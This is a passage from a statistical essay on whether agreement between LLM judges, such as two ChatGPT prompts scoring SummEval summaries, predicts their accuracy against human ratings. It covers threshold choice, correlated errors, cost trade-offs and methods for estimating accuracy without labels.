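Narayanan examined what this split means for LLM judges, using six versions of Qwen2.5, an open model, with 0.5 billion to 32 billion parameters. Each version rated all 1,600 summaries on the four dimensions. To get each score, Narayanan averaged the digits from 1 to 5, weighted by the probability the model assigned to each, instead of having the model write out a score. Narayanan then correlated the same scores with each panel's average, so only the human standard changed.

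Increasing the model's size improved its agreement with the experts but not with the crowdworkers. Averaged over the dimensions, the correlation with the experts rose from 0.13 for the smallest model to a moderate 0.55 for the largest, while the correlation with the crowdworkers stayed between 0.02 and 0.05.

Careless answers can't explain the gap, because the crowdworkers agreed with one another too well. The average scores from two panels of five such crowdworkers should correlate at about 0.83. For panels of three experts, the figure ranges from 0.71 on relevance to 0.96 on consistency. Both panels would therefore count as reliable in a correction for random error.

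The experts did no better than the model at predicting the crowdworkers' scores, so the model was not the problem either. The experts' correlations with the crowd average ranged from 0.01 to 0.07. Narayanan also tested Fabbri and colleagues' explanation that the crowdworkers were rating overall quality on all four dimensions instead of judging each one separately. If so, their overall scores should have followed the experts' overall scores, but the correlation was only 0.07.

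The system that wrote a summary accounted for 18% to 34% of the variation in the experts' scores, but only about 1% of the variation in the crowdworkers', which is what chance would produce. The article being summarized accounted for 11% to 16% of the variation in the crowdworkers' scores, compared with about 6% expected by chance. The crowdworkers seem to have been consistent about something that had little to do with how well each system performed.

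Narayanan doesn't identify the cause or claim that either panel is right. One mundane possibility is an error in the data. If SummEval's files matched the crowdworkers' scores to the right articles but the wrong summaries, the results would look much like these, and Narayanan's controls would not detect the error.

The experts are the more useful standard for comparing summarizers, because their scores distinguish between systems and the crowdworkers' don't. But R is calculated without human scores, so it is the same whichever panel a developer wants to match. If ChatGPT's scores were as unrelated to the crowdworkers' scores as Qwen's were, a high R would not help predict agreement with the crowdworkers. The original test supports using R only to predict agreement with three particular experts.

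### The missing repeat with newer models

No published study appears to have repeated the test with a current model. Doing so would be cheap, since SummEval already has the human scores and the only new expense would be scoring the summaries under two prompts. Several recent studies have used newer judges on SummEval, but for other purposes. For example, *SLMJury* (Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava, 2026) compared 16 small open models with SummEval's human scores but did not test whether agreement between two prompts predicts accuracy.

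Their absence matters most for fluency, where the original result was strongest. In *Rating Roulette*, Haldar and Hockenmaier (2025) had three open models score SummEval three times with the same prompt and settings. Two, a version of DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-32B, scored coherence and factual consistency fairly consistently across runs, but all three had very low self-agreement on fluency. If a model's scores vary that much, a low R could reflect random variation between runs more than any difference between RTS and MCQ. The original test avoided most of that variation by running ChatGPT at a temperature of zero.

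Low self-agreement may partly be another effect of similar scores. Haldar and Hockenmaier measured it with Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance. They point out that when 95% of items have the same label, two raters will agree on 90.5% of them by chance. A model that gives most summaries the same fluency score could give the same scores again nearly every time and still have a low alpha.

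Newer judges can also be systematically wrong about fluency. In *LLM Judges Can Encode More About Summary Quality Than Their Scores Report*, Gemma 3 and Qwen 3.5 had alphas of −0.42 and −0.11 with the experts on fluency, compared with 0.48 to 0.64 on the other dimensions. A negative alpha means less agreement than chance. The study suggests that its instructions may have contributed, because they described a fluent summary as having no formatting problems, and every SummEval summary is in lower case.

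Two prompts that share such an instruction could mark down the same summaries and agree closely. If the penalty varied between summaries, it could raise R while lowering P, and the check would then be most reassuring where the judge made the same mistake with both prompts. An equal penalty for every summary would leave R and P unchanged.

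## Where should the threshold be set?

Shen and colleagues did not suggest a value for the threshold r, which they considered hard to choose. But their appendix lists R and P for every system and dimension, so readers can work out how different thresholds would have performed on SummEval. Thresholds of 0.4 and 0.5 partly separate better scores from worse ones, but they produce many false passes, and no single value suits all four dimensions.

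### Four thresholds on 48 cases

Twelve systems and four dimensions make 48 cases. Counting the rule's mistakes also requires a standard for P. In the counts below, RTS scores are adequate if their Spearman correlation with the experts is at least 0.3. This cutoff is arbitrary and fairly lenient, since a correlation of 0.3 accounts for only 9% of the variation in the experts' ranking. Even so, ChatGPT met it in 18 of the 48 cases. These figures are calculated from the published tables.

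| Threshold r | Cases accepted | Adequate among accepted | Cases sent to people | Adequate among sent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 38 | 17 | 10 | 1 |
| 0.4 | 27 | 14 | 21 | 4 |
| 0.5 | 16 | 10 | 32 | 8 |
| 0.6 | 3 | 2 | 45 | 16 |

(M12 on coherence has an R of exactly 0.500 to three decimal places, and counts as failing at 0.5.)

At a threshold of 0.4, the scores are adequate in 52% of the accepted cases and 19% of the rejected ones. R is therefore informative about adequacy, but it is a poor guarantee because nearly half of the accepted cases are false passes. Raising the threshold to 0.5 cuts the false passes from 13 to 6, but people would then have to score 8 of the 18 cases where ChatGPT was adequate.

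How well the rule performs depends heavily on the minimum P that counts as adequate. With a minimum of 0.2, about the smallest correlation distinguishable from zero with 100 summaries, an R threshold of 0.4 does well. The scores are adequate in 24 of the 27 accepted cases and 8 of the 21 rejected ones. With a minimum P of 0.4, they are adequate in only 10 of the accepted cases and none of the rejected ones. On this dataset, an R above 0.4 was therefore decent evidence that ChatGPT's scores were better than chance, but weak evidence that they were good.

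It also matters which scores a team reports. Of the 27 cases accepted at 0.4, 18 are adequate by the original standard of 0.3 if the team reports MCQ scores, compared with 14 if it reports RTS scores. Most of the difference comes from relevance. On the other three dimensions, MCQ is adequate in 9 of the 15 accepted cases and RTS in 8.

On relevance, every system passes a threshold of 0.4, even though half of them have a P below 0.3 for RTS. A stricter threshold doesn't fix this. At 0.5, five of the eight accepted systems are adequate, but at 0.55 only one of three is.

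Coherence is the easiest dimension for the rule. At a threshold of 0.4, the scores are adequate for five of the seven accepted systems, and at 0.5 they are adequate for all three. Consistency is harder because no threshold can accept M11, where the scores are adequate, and reject M12, which is a false pass at 0.4 and has a slightly higher R. On fluency, the scores are adequate only for M20. M10 and M9 both have a higher R, so any threshold low enough to accept M20 also accepts these two false passes.

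Counting the dimensions separately overstates how much work the rule saves. People who read a summary to rate its fluency can rate its coherence with little extra effort, so most of the saving comes from systems that nobody has to read. At a threshold of 0.4, only M20, the GPT-2 model, passes on all four dimensions, and the experts ranked it eleventh of the twelve systems. People would still have to read the output of the other eleven, including every system that a developer would seriously consider using.

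### R is itself an estimate

R comes from a sample of outputs, so a different 100 articles would give a different value. Fisher's transformation gives an approximate 95% interval. It converts R to

z = ½ ln[(1 + R) / (1 − R)],

adds and subtracts 1.96/√(N − 3), and converts the two results back to correlations. For R = 0.40 and N = 100, z is 0.424 and the margin is 0.199. The interval for z therefore runs from 0.225 to 0.623, which corresponds to correlations of about 0.22 and 0.55. The formula was designed for Pearson's correlation, and with Spearman's coefficient and many tied scores the true interval is probably a little wider.

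That range is wide for a rule with a cutoff at R = 0.4. In 35 of the 48 cases, the interval around R includes 0.4, so another sample of articles could plausibly have reversed the decision. A system whose true R is 0.5 has roughly a one in ten chance of scoring below 0.4 on 100 summaries.

A more careful rule would take the uncertainty into account. *Answering the Call for a Standard Reliability Measure for Coding Data* (Hayes and Krippendorff, 2007) does this for Krippendorff's alpha by bootstrapping, or recalculating the coefficient on thousands of random resamples of the data. In the paper's example, five people rated the tone of 40 newspaper articles, with an alpha of 0.76. Based on the resamples, there was about a 1% probability that the true alpha was below 0.70 and about a 95% probability that it was below 0.80. A team could resample summaries in the same way to estimate the chance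 that a system's true R is below the threshold. For M8 on coherence, where R was 0.464, Fisher's approximation gives about a 22% chance that the true value is below 0.4.

However, greater certainty about R would not have prevented the false passes. R's whole interval lies above 0.4 in nine cases, but the RTS scores are adequate in only four of them, three of which are M20. The interval lies entirely below 0.4 in four cases, and the RTS scores are adequate in none of them. P is also uncertain, with an interval of about 0.11 to 0.47 for a measured value of 0.30, so a larger study would probably move some cases across the line in both directions.

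Reducing the sampling error in R costs little because R needs no human scores. Narrowing the interval around an R of 0.40 to about 0.05 on each side takes roughly 1,100 outputs. Scoring that many summaries with LLMs would cost tens of dollars at the 2023 price of about 2 dollars per 100, while people would need about 110 hours to score them.

### Why one cut-off does not transfer

More data would not produce a universal threshold, because R depends on the outputs as well as on the judge. Suppose that each prompt's score equals the summary's true quality plus an error, and that the errors under the two prompts are unrelated. If V is the variance of true quality and E is the variance of each error, the expected Pearson correlation between the prompts is

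R = V / (V + E).

With V and E both equal to 1, R is 0.5. If a more uniform system produces summaries whose quality has half the standard deviation, V drops to 0.25 and R to 0.2, although the judge's errors are the same size. A threshold of 0.4 would accept the scores for the first system and reject those for the second. P would fall too, though not necessarily by the same amount, because it also depends on the errors in the human scores. A threshold chosen on a mixed set of old summarizers may therefore be too strict or too lenient for new ones that are similar to each other.

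The way a team produces the scores also changes the correlation. Elangovan and colleagues had Claude 3 Sonnet score each SummEval summary 20 times and compared the results with three experts' scores. On relevance, the same underlying scores gave a Spearman correlation of 0.39 between the medians and 0.48 between the means. Medians on a five-point scale produce many more ties. A threshold that suits single whole-number scores may be too low for averaged ones.

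The choice of coefficient matters even more. A threshold of 0.5 accepts 16 of the 48 cases with Spearman's coefficient, 14 with Pearson's and only 8 with Kendall's tau, which usually gives smaller values on the same data. On SummEval, requiring a pass with every coefficient doesn't help, because only three of the seven cases that pass all three at 0.5 are adequate.

Switching from a correlation to a chance-corrected coefficient can change the conclusion. Elangovan and colleagues compared relevance scores from G-Eval, a GPT-4-based evaluation method, with the experts' scores. The Spearman correlation was 0.53, which many researchers would call moderate, but Krippendorff's alpha was 0.25, which most would reject. A threshold such as 0.5, which Ahmed and colleagues later used for a similar rule, means little unless we know which coefficient and type of score it applies to.

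### The conventional cut-offs of 0.667 and 0.8

The usual benchmarks for Krippendorff's alpha, 0.667 and 0.8, would make the check almost useless on SummEval if they were used as thresholds for R. A threshold of 0.8 rejects all 48 cases, and 0.667 accepts only M20 on consistency. The benchmarks are meant for alpha. *Re-FRAME the Meeting Summarization SCOPE* (2025), for instance, counts an alpha of at least 0.667 as moderate agreement and at least 0.8 as strong, and reports 0.839 for factuality and 0.762 for relevance among its human annotators. Hayes and Krippendorff point out that alpha is identical to Spearman's correlation when there are two raters, an ordinal scale and no tied ranks, but scores from 1 to 5 produce many ties.

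The 0.8 benchmark also began as a rule of thumb for how much noise one kind of research could tolerate, not as an estimate of how often coders who agree are right. *Reliability Measurement without Limits* (Reidsma and Carletta, 2008) traces it to a 1980 remark by Klaus Krippendorff about content analysis, in which people sort texts into categories and researchers then look for correlations between the categories. Krippendorff observed that these correlations tended not to be significant when the coding had a reliability below 0.8.

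Krippendorff (1992) explains in *Recent Developments in Reliability Analysis* that treating agreement as reliability also requires the coders to be interchangeable. If any two suitable people could have done the coding, agreement between the two who did it suggests that others would produce much the same data. In *Inter-coder agreement in ATLAS.ti*, a guide for users of text-coding software, Krippendorff adds that coders must work independently. Choosing close acquaintances as coders, or letting coders settle their doubts by consensus, makes agreement look better than it is.

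Two prompts given to one model are even less independent than two coders who know each other. A high R suggests that a third prompt to the same model would give similar scores, but the user wants to know what scores people would give. Krippendorff's guide calls a comparison with a trusted standard a test of accuracy and treats it as stronger evidence than agreement between coders.

*Can We Hide Machines in the Crowd?* (2025) uses alpha in a way closer to the user's question. It adds a language model to a group of human annotators and calculates alpha for the mixed group to test whether the model agrees with people about as well as they agree with one another. Elangovan and colleagues would still object that people and models are not interchangeable, since people supply the correct answers. The method also needs human labels, which the agreement check was supposed to avoid.

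Even between human coders, agreement of 0.8 does not guarantee that their labels are reliable enough to test a model against. Krippendorff's rule of thumb assumed that disagreements were random, and Reidsma and Carletta simulated what happens when they are not. They generated 3,000 items with known correct labels, altered some labels to imitate human mistakes, and trained a neural network on the result. When the mistakes were random, the network learned to ignore many of them, and its true accuracy was higher than the accuracy measured against the altered labels. When the simulated coders overused one label, the network learned to overuse it too, so tests against the altered labels overstated its accuracy, in some conditions even when kappa between the coders was above 0.8.

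The simulation was about training data, not LLM judges, but systematic mistakes are a problem for any agreement threshold.

### What each mistake costs

With no natural cut-off, the choice of r comes down to the cost of a false pass compared with the cost of unnecessary human work. If H is the cost of a human evaluation and L is the loss from a false pass, the expected cost per case is

C(r) = H × Pr(R ≤ r) + L × Pr(R > r and the scores are inadequate).

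The formula leaves out the model's fees, which are small, and assumes that a human evaluation prevents the loss. For a single case, the rule is to accept the automatic scores when the probability that they are inadequate is below H/L.

Suppose each human evaluation takes 10 hours, which is Shen and colleagues' estimate for 100 summaries, and people evaluate each of the 48 cases separately. A false pass might lead a team to spend time improving the wrong summarizer. The table shows the total hours spent on human evaluation and wasted because of false passes, if each false pass wastes 10, 20 or 40 hours.

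| Policy | L = 10 hours | L = 20 hours | L = 40 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accept all automatic scores | 300 | 600 | 1,200 |
| r = 0.3 | 310 | 520 | 940 |
| r = 0.4 | 340 | 470 | 730 |
| r = 0.5 | 380 | 440 | 560 |
| r = 0.6 | 460 | 470 | 490 |
| Human evaluation of every case | 480 | 480 | 480 |

If a false pass wastes 20 hours, the best of the four thresholds is 0.5, which uses 440 hours, only 8% less than having people evaluate everything. If a false pass wastes 10 hours, it is better to skip the check and accept all the scores, and if it wastes 40, it is better to have people evaluate every case. With these four thresholds, the check is better than both alternatives only when a false pass wastes between about 1.1 and 3 times as much time as a human evaluation takes.

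That range is narrow because R only weakly separates adequate scores from inadequate ones. With a better indicator, the accepted cases would contain fewer false passes, and the check would be worth using over a wider range of costs. The figures are also somewhat optimistic because the best threshold was chosen on the same 48 cases used to measure its cost. Another judge or dataset could give quite different results.

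A developer with a new task can usually make a reasonable guess at H and L. The probability that scores with a given R are inadequate is much harder to guess. Estimating it requires cases that people have already scored, so some later methods fit the threshold to a calibration set of human labels.

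## Under what conditions does agreement imply accuracy?

Agreement between two judges implies accuracy only when their errors are unrelated or when the strength of the relationship between their errors is known. When agreement and accuracy are measured as correlations, a short formula relates them exactly.

### The formula

Take the human scores and each judge's scores for the same outputs, and rescale each list to a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. The best straight-line prediction of judge 1's score from the human score h is P₁h, where P₁ is that judge's human correlation. The judge's error, e, is whatever this prediction misses, so the two judges' scores are

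x₁ = P₁h + e₁ and x₂ = P₂h + e₂.

The errors are uncorrelated with h, because the straight line has already captured everything that rises and falls with it. Their variances are 1 − P₁² and 1 − P₂². With the scores rescaled, R is simply the average of x₁ times x₂, and multiplying out the two expressions gives

R = P₁P₂ + c√[(1 − P₁²)(1 − P₂²)],

where c is the correlation between the two judges' errors. This is the formula for a partial correlation with its terms rearranged, so it holds for any three lists of scores. It also holds for Spearman's coefficient if c comes from ranks.

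If the errors are unrelated, c is 0 and R is the product of the two accuracies. Two equally good judges with an R of 0.64 must each have a human correlation of 0.8. But if c can take any value, we can infer almost nothing about accuracy from R alone. Two judges whose scores are unrelated to human scores will have an R of 0.9 if their errors correlate at 0.9.

A worse pair of judges can therefore agree more than a better pair:

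| | P for each judge | c | R |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good judges, unrelated errors | 0.8 | 0 | 0.64 |
| Poor judges, shared errors | 0.3 | 0.67 | 0.70 |

A threshold of 0.65 would accept the poor judges and reject the good ones.

R can still be useful for comparing systems if c is about the same for all of them. With c fixed at 0.4, two judges that each have a P of 0.3 have an R of 0.45, and two that each have a P of 0.6 have an R of 0.62. A developer could tell from R which system the judges score more accurately, but not how accurately they score either one.

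Even careful judges can make the same errors. The seven judges that Chen and colleagues tested usually noticed when an edit made a claim cover more cases, but largely missed it when an edit made a claim more certain. All seven were better at noticing the first kind of change, so any two of them would often miss the same change and agree. A single judge's repeated errors can also look like consistency. In Zhu's marking experiment, the index of internal consistency was 0.52 for error-free marks and stayed at 0.52 with Claude Haiku 4.5's mistakes, which were clustered. Scattering those mistakes at random would have lowered the index to about 0.47.

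### How much error did ChatGPT's two prompts share?

Shen and colleagues published R and both values of P for every system, so anyone can solve the formula for c. The table shows the results for four cases, using Pearson correlations. The last two columns are calculated from the published values.

| System and dimension | R | P, RTS | P, MCQ | P₁P₂ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| M20, consistency | 0.664 | 0.501 | 0.442 | 0.22 | 0.57 |
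| M17, relevance | 0.479 | 0.199 | 0.285 | 0.06 | 0.45 |
| M12, consistency | 0.486 | 0.020 | −0.059 | 0.00 | 0.49 |
| M10, consistency | 0.297 | 0.452 | 0.273 | 0.12 | 0.20 |

For M20, someone who assumed that the two prompts' errors were unrelated would estimate that each prompt had a correlation of about 0.81 with human judgments. The actual correlations were 0.50 and 0.44. If the errors had been unrelated, two prompts with those correlations would have correlated with each other at only 0.22.

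M12 is close to the extreme case in which judges agree without being accurate at all. ChatGPT's scores under the two prompts agreed at 0.486, but neither set correlated with the experts' scores. The experts' scores hardly varied, which left little variation for ChatGPT's scores to match.

The two prompts shared error in almost every case, with c averaging 0.37 across all 48 combinations of system and dimension and positive in 47. The exception is M17 on consistency, where R and c are both about −0.01. In the other 47, P₁P₂ never accounts for more than half of R, so most of the agreement between the prompts was about something other than what the experts' scores measured. With 100 summaries per system, any single value of c could be off by about 0.2, but sampling error wouldn't make nearly all of them positive.

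The formula also helps explain why the check failed on relevance. M8's P₁P₂ was 0.21 and shared error added 0.30, for an R of 0.51. M17's P₁P₂ was only 0.06, but shared error added 0.42, for an R of 0.48. The extra shared error on M17 offset nearly all of the difference in accuracy. On consistency, R varied more because of shared error than because of accuracy. The contribution of shared error ranged from −0.01 to 0.51 across the twelve systems, while P₁P₂ ranged from about 0 to 0.22.

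### Could noisy human scores explain it?

In this formula, an error is any departure from the human scores, including one where the judges are right and the people are wrong. In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman showed that random error in either list of scores pulls a correlation towards zero, an effect now known as attenuation. If T is a judge's correlation with the true quality of the summaries, and H is the reliability of the human scores, then

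P = T√H.

H is about 0.71 for the expert panel on relevance in Narayanan's figures, so even a perfect judge could have a P of only 0.84. Two perfect judges would agree completely, and the formula would give a c of 1 even though neither had made a mistake.

Noise of this kind can't account for much of the shared error in the table. If the two prompts' departures from true quality were unrelated, H would equal P₁P₂/R. Reliability would then have to be 0.33 for M20 on consistency and 0.12 for M17 on relevance, but Narayanan estimates 0.96 and 0.71. Correcting for reliability with those estimates lowers c only from 0.57 to 0.56 for M20 and from 0.45 to 0.44 for M17. The estimates cover all the systems together, and the experts' scores may be less reliable within a single system, where summaries differ less. But reliability would have to be far lower to change the conclusion.

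### Yes-or-no judgments

Many judges give a verdict, such as whether an answer is correct, instead of a score. Suppose two judges are each right on 80% of items. If their errors are unrelated, both are right on 64% of items and both are wrong on 4%. They therefore agree on 68% of items, and their shared verdict is right on 94% of those.

If the errors are correlated, the judges agree more often, but their agreement means less:

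| Error correlation | Items on which they agree | Agreed verdicts that are right |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 68% | 94% |
| 0.4 | 81% | 87% |
| 0.8 | 94% | 82% |
| 1 | 100% | 80% |

In the last row, the second judge adds nothing. An error correlation of 0.4 is realistic, since *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) measured an average of 0.39 among nine LLM judges.

Two judges' errors can be correlated even if neither judge influences the other. For example, if half the items are easy and half are hard, and each judge is right on 95% of the easy ones and 65% of the hard ones, each is right on 80% overall. Even if their errors are unrelated within each half, the overall error correlation is 0.14, because both judges make most of their mistakes on the hard items.

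For two judges with error rates e₁ and e₂, who are both wrong on a share b of the items, the agreement rate is

A = 1 − e₁ − e₂ + 2b.

*Detecting Errors and Estimating Accuracy on Unlabeled Data with Self-training Ensembles* (2021) uses an equivalent formula to show when agreement happens to equal accuracy. The agreement rate equals the first judge's accuracy if exactly half of the second judge's errors fall on items that the first judge also gets wrong. In the paper's example, two classifiers each label two of four items correctly, and they agree on two. The 50% agreement rate equals each classifier's accuracy, yet only one of the two labels they agree on is correct. For two judges who are each right 80% of the time, agreement equals accuracy when their errors have a correlation of 0.375, which nobody could verify without labels.

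Agreement also doesn't distinguish good judges from very bad ones. On yes-or-no questions, two judges with unrelated errors agree on 68% of items if each is right 80% of the time, and also if each is right 20% of the time. *Estimating Accuracy from Unlabeled Data* (Platanios, Poon and colleagues, 2017) starts from the idea that classifiers that agree are more likely to be correct. For such questions, this holds only if the classifiers are better than chance.

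Agreement is stronger evidence of accuracy when there are more options, because two wrong judges may pick different wrong answers. With five options and errors spread evenly over the four wrong ones, two independent judges with 80% accuracy agree on 65% of items and are right on 98% of those. The effect is smaller for scores from 1 to 5, because a judge that wrongly scores an item whose correct score is 4 is more likely to give it a 3 or a 5 than a 1.

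### What a third judge adds

With two judges there is one measured quantity, R, and three unknowns, P₁, P₂ and c. Assuming that c is 0 still leaves two unknowns, so R gives only the product of the two accuracies. A third judge provides two more correlations. If all three judges' errors are unrelated, then

R₁₂ = P₁P₂, R₁₃ = P₁P₃ and R₂₃ = P₂P₃,

and therefore

P₁² = R₁₂R₁₃ / R₂₃.

For example, if the three correlations are 0.56, 0.48 and 0.42, judge 1's correlation with human scores is the square root of 0.56 × 0.48 / 0.42, or 0.8. The same calculation, which requires no human scores, gives 0.7 and 0.6 for the other two judges.

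McColl, Vogelzang and colleagues (2014), in *Extended triple collocation*, derived an equivalent formula for measurements of the Earth, where the true value is often unknown. They used it to estimate how well ocean buoys, satellites and a weather model measured wind. These work in very different ways, so it was reasonable to assume that their errors were independent. But the estimates for the buoys and the weather model changed when the team switched to a different satellite product, which should have made no difference. The changes were too large to be sampling error, and the likely causes included small violations of the assumptions. McColl and colleagues warn that the results are particularly sensitive to the assumption of independent errors.

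The estimate also needs a lot of data. McColl and colleagues cite a recommended sample of about 500 sets of measurements and had more than 32,000 for each satellite product. SummEval has only 100 summaries per system.

When two of the three judges share errors, the formula can rank them above a better third judge. The two poor judges from earlier each have a P of 0.3 and a c of 0.67. If the third judge has a P of 0.8 and unrelated errors, the poor judges correlate with each other at 0.70 but with the good judge at only 0.24. The formula then estimates P at 0.84 for each poor judge and 0.29 for the good one, so anyone choosing a judge by these estimates would reject the only good one.

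*Estimation of Test Error Rates, Disease Prevalence and Relative Risk* (Walter and Irwig, 1988) describes the same danger in medicine. Three radiologists examined chest X-rays of 1,692 male workers in asbestos mines and mills for thickening of the lining around the lungs. The second radiologist missed an estimated 36% of the true cases, compared with 24% and 25% for the other two. Walter and Irwig note that the second radiologist may have been less accurate, or that the other two may have made the same mistakes, and the data fit either explanation.

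They also show why yes-or-no judgments require at least three judges. Each judge has an unknown false positive rate and an unknown false negative rate, and the true share of positive items is also unknown. Two judges give five unknowns but only three independent pieces of data. Three judges give seven unknowns and seven pieces of data. Four judges give nine unknowns and 15 pieces of data, and the extra data make it possible to test whether the judges' errors are independent.

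Judges can pass that test even when their errors are correlated, because the test can't distinguish an error they all share equally from accuracy. Suppose four judges each correlate with humans at P = 0.3, and the errors of every pair correlate at c = 0.67. Every pair of judges then correlates at R = 0.70. These correlations fit the independent-error formula exactly, but the formula gives each judge a human correlation of 0.84 instead of 0.3.

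### Estimating error rates without correct labels

Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, gave the standard method for doing this with categories instead of scores. In one of their examples, five anaesthetists rated patients' fitness for surgery on a four-point scale, and nobody knew the correct rating. The method works in a loop:

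1. Guess each item's true label, for instance from the majority vote.
2. Treat those guesses as correct and estimate how often each rater confuses one label with another.
3. Use these error rates to recalculate the probability of each possible true label, giving more weight to raters who seem more accurate.
4. Repeat the second and third steps until the estimates stop changing.

The standard model assumes that raters' errors are independent given an item's true label. *Estimating the Accuracies of Multiple Classifiers Without Labeled Data* (Jaffe, Nadler and Kluger, 2014) presents a faster method with a similar goal for yes-or-no classifiers. The method uses the fact that the covariance between any two classifiers is the product of two numbers, one for each classifier, which is the same form as R = P₁P₂.

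Shared errors undermine Dawid and Skene's method from the start. If most of the raters make the same mistake on an item, the method's first guess is wrong and the raters who got it right look inaccurate, so the next round gives them less weight. Kohli tested the method on nine LLM judges, using the majority of 100 human labels per item as the correct answer. On MNLI, the method was right on 70.7% of items, compared with 72.0% for a simple majority vote. On AlphaNLI, which asks for the better of two explanations, it was right on 89.5%, compared with 88.7% for the vote. Kohli attributes the failure on MNLI to the strong correlation between the judges' errors.

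*Can We Trust This Evaluation?* (2026) presents a more recent and more cautious model of how several LLM judges choose between two answers under altered conditions, such as a reversed answer order. For each item, the model estimates a hidden preference, defined as the judges' consensus rather than the correct answer, and separates it from each judge's general leanings and the effects of the altered conditions. When the model assesses one judge, it estimates the hidden preference from the other judges only, so that a judge can't confirm its own answer. A judge can still match the hidden preference perfectly by sharing the other judges' mistakes.

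### Agreement between different methods

In psychology, *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix* (Campbell and Fiske, 1959) defines reliability as agreement between two attempts to measure the same trait by methods that are as similar as possible, and validity as agreement between attempts by methods that are as different as possible. Independence between methods is a matter of degree, so reliability and validity lie on a continuum. RTS and MCQ are two prompts to the same model, so R is much closer to reliability than to validity.

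Agreement between different methods is called convergent validity, and Campbell and Fiske considered it insufficient. A high correlation between two tests may mean that they measure the same trait, or that their methods share a feature. Telling these apart requires measuring several traits with several methods. A test should correlate more strongly with another method's measure of the same trait than with measures of different traits, even when those measures use the same method as the test.

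Many tests did not meet this standard. In a 1934 study, researchers scored schoolchildren's traits with two methods, classmates' ratings and a word-association test. The classmates' ratings of courtesy and honesty correlated at 0.74, but the two methods' measures of courtesy correlated at only 0.13. The classmates seem to have had a general opinion of each child that affected every rating.

A developer could apply the same test to an LLM judge without any human scores. Scoring four dimensions with two prompts gives eight lists of scores and 28 pairwise correlations, and the agreement check uses only four of these. If RTS scores for consistency correlated as strongly with MCQ scores for fluency as with MCQ scores for consistency, a high R on consistency would probably reflect the judge's general impression of the summary.

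The results would need careful interpretation, because well-written summaries may really be more accurate. The test would also miss an error confined to one dimension, such as a misleading definition of consistency that appears in both prompts. *Throwing Out the Bathwater but Keeping the Baby*, which proposes an updated version of Campbell and Fiske's framework, reports that the statistical models used to analyse these tables often fail to produce a solution, and that psychologists still disagree about which model is best.

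### What does low agreement show?

Low agreement proves that at least one method departs from human judgment, because two methods that matched the human scores perfectly would also match each other. It doesn't show which one does, or whether both do. An R of 0.3 could come from a perfect method and one with a P of 0.3, or from two methods with unrelated errors and a P of about 0.55 each.

Low agreement also doesn't prove that either method is very inaccurate. If each method's correlation with human scores (P) is at least p, the lowest possible correlation between the two methods (R) is 2p² − 1, which occurs when their errors are exact opposites. If R is below 0.28, then at least one method must have a P below 0.8. For a P of 0.7, the limit is −0.02, so a positive R can't rule out that both methods reach 0.7.

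The limit is more useful if the errors are not negatively correlated, as was true in nearly all SummEval cases. The lowest possible R is then p², so an R below 0.4 means that at least one method has a P below 0.63. But neither ChatGPT prompt reached a Pearson correlation of 0.63 with the experts for any system, so this was also true of the systems that passed.

Low agreement can be misleading. On consistency, M10 had an R of 0.297, so it would go to human evaluators at a threshold of 0.4, yet its P for RTS was 0.452, the third highest of the twelve systems. Its R was low partly because the two prompts shared fewer errors than usual. M12 would pass the same threshold with an R of 0.486, despite having no detectable accuracy.

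When two judges disagree on a yes-or-no question with a correct answer, exactly one of them is wrong. If they disagree on 19% of items, their error rates must add up to at least 19%, so their average accuracy is at most about 90%. It may be much lower, because the disagreements don't include items that both judges get wrong. In the earlier example with an error correlation of 0.4, the judges also disagree on 19% of items, but their average accuracy is only 80%.

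Logical rules can reveal some of the errors that agreement hides. Platanios and colleagues use the rule that some labels exclude each other, so predictions that break it must include at least one mistake. On four datasets, they estimated accuracy to within a few percentage points without any labeled data. A similar check for an LLM judge would look for circular preferences, such as preferring summary A to B, B to C, and C to A. At least one of those choices must be wrong if the summaries have a consistent order of quality.

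Resolving a disagreement is easier if one judge is known to be better. If two judges are right on 90% and 70% of items and their errors are unrelated, the better one is right in 79% of their disagreements. But reliably identifying the better judge takes human labels. A third judge can break the tie, but if it shares errors with one of the other two, it will tend to agree with that judge even when that judge is wrong.

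## How independent are two LLM judges?

Two LLM judges usually make many of the same errors, even when different companies made them. A developer who wants a more independent second opinion could change the prompt, use another model from the same family, use another company's model, or use a method other than a language model. Using a different model helps more than asking the same one again. But switching companies adds little on average, and which two models are paired often matters more.

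### One model asked twice

Asking the same model a question again adds almost no new information. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (Yang, Hou and Yang, 2026) tested this on LLMBar, a set of 419 difficult comparisons between two responses. Each judge ran several times at a temperature of 0.7, so that its answers could vary. Errors correlated between runs at 0.94 to 0.97 for Qwen3 models and 0.66 to 0.71 for MiniMax models. For the smallest Qwen3 model, a majority vote over five runs was right 48.2% of the time, compared with 46.3% for a single run.

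ChatGPT's errors under two different prompts on SummEval had an average correlation of only 0.37. Changing the prompt may change the errors more than repeating a run does, but the figures for prompts and repeated runs come from different models, tasks and kinds of error, so the prompt may not explain the difference.

In *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, Li, Yu and Li (2026) tried a smaller change by listing the answer options in a different order. They replaced one judge's answers at a time with its answers to the reordered questions, and left the rest of a panel of about 30 judges alone. In 86 of 91 comparisons, the judge's errors remained more strongly correlated with the other judges' errors than if its answers had changed equally often at random. In 37 comparisons, the correlation was stronger than before the reordering. A judge can therefore change many of its answers and still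 make the mistakes that other models make.

### Same family or another company?

*LLMs as a Jury* (Liu, 2026) gives the clearest comparison of error correlations within and across model families, though its models solved problems instead of judging answers. The average error correlation was 0.68 between repeated samples from one model, 0.52 among three sizes of Qwen3, and 0.47 among four models from different companies. Using different models from the same family lowered the correlation by 0.16, and using models from different companies lowered it by only another 0.05.

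How much a given correlation matters depends on whether wrong answers can differ. Wrong answers usually do differ in competition mathematics, and when Liu's four models all agreed on a MATH-500 problem, they were right 99.5% of the time. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level multiple-choice science questions, their unanimous answers were right only 76.9% of the time. Some of the unanimous mistakes came from a shared habit, such as reporting a quantity in the usual textbook unit when the question called for another. An LLM judge that picks a score from 1 to 5 is closer to the multiple-choice case because it also has few wrong answers to choose from.

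### Nine judges, about two votes

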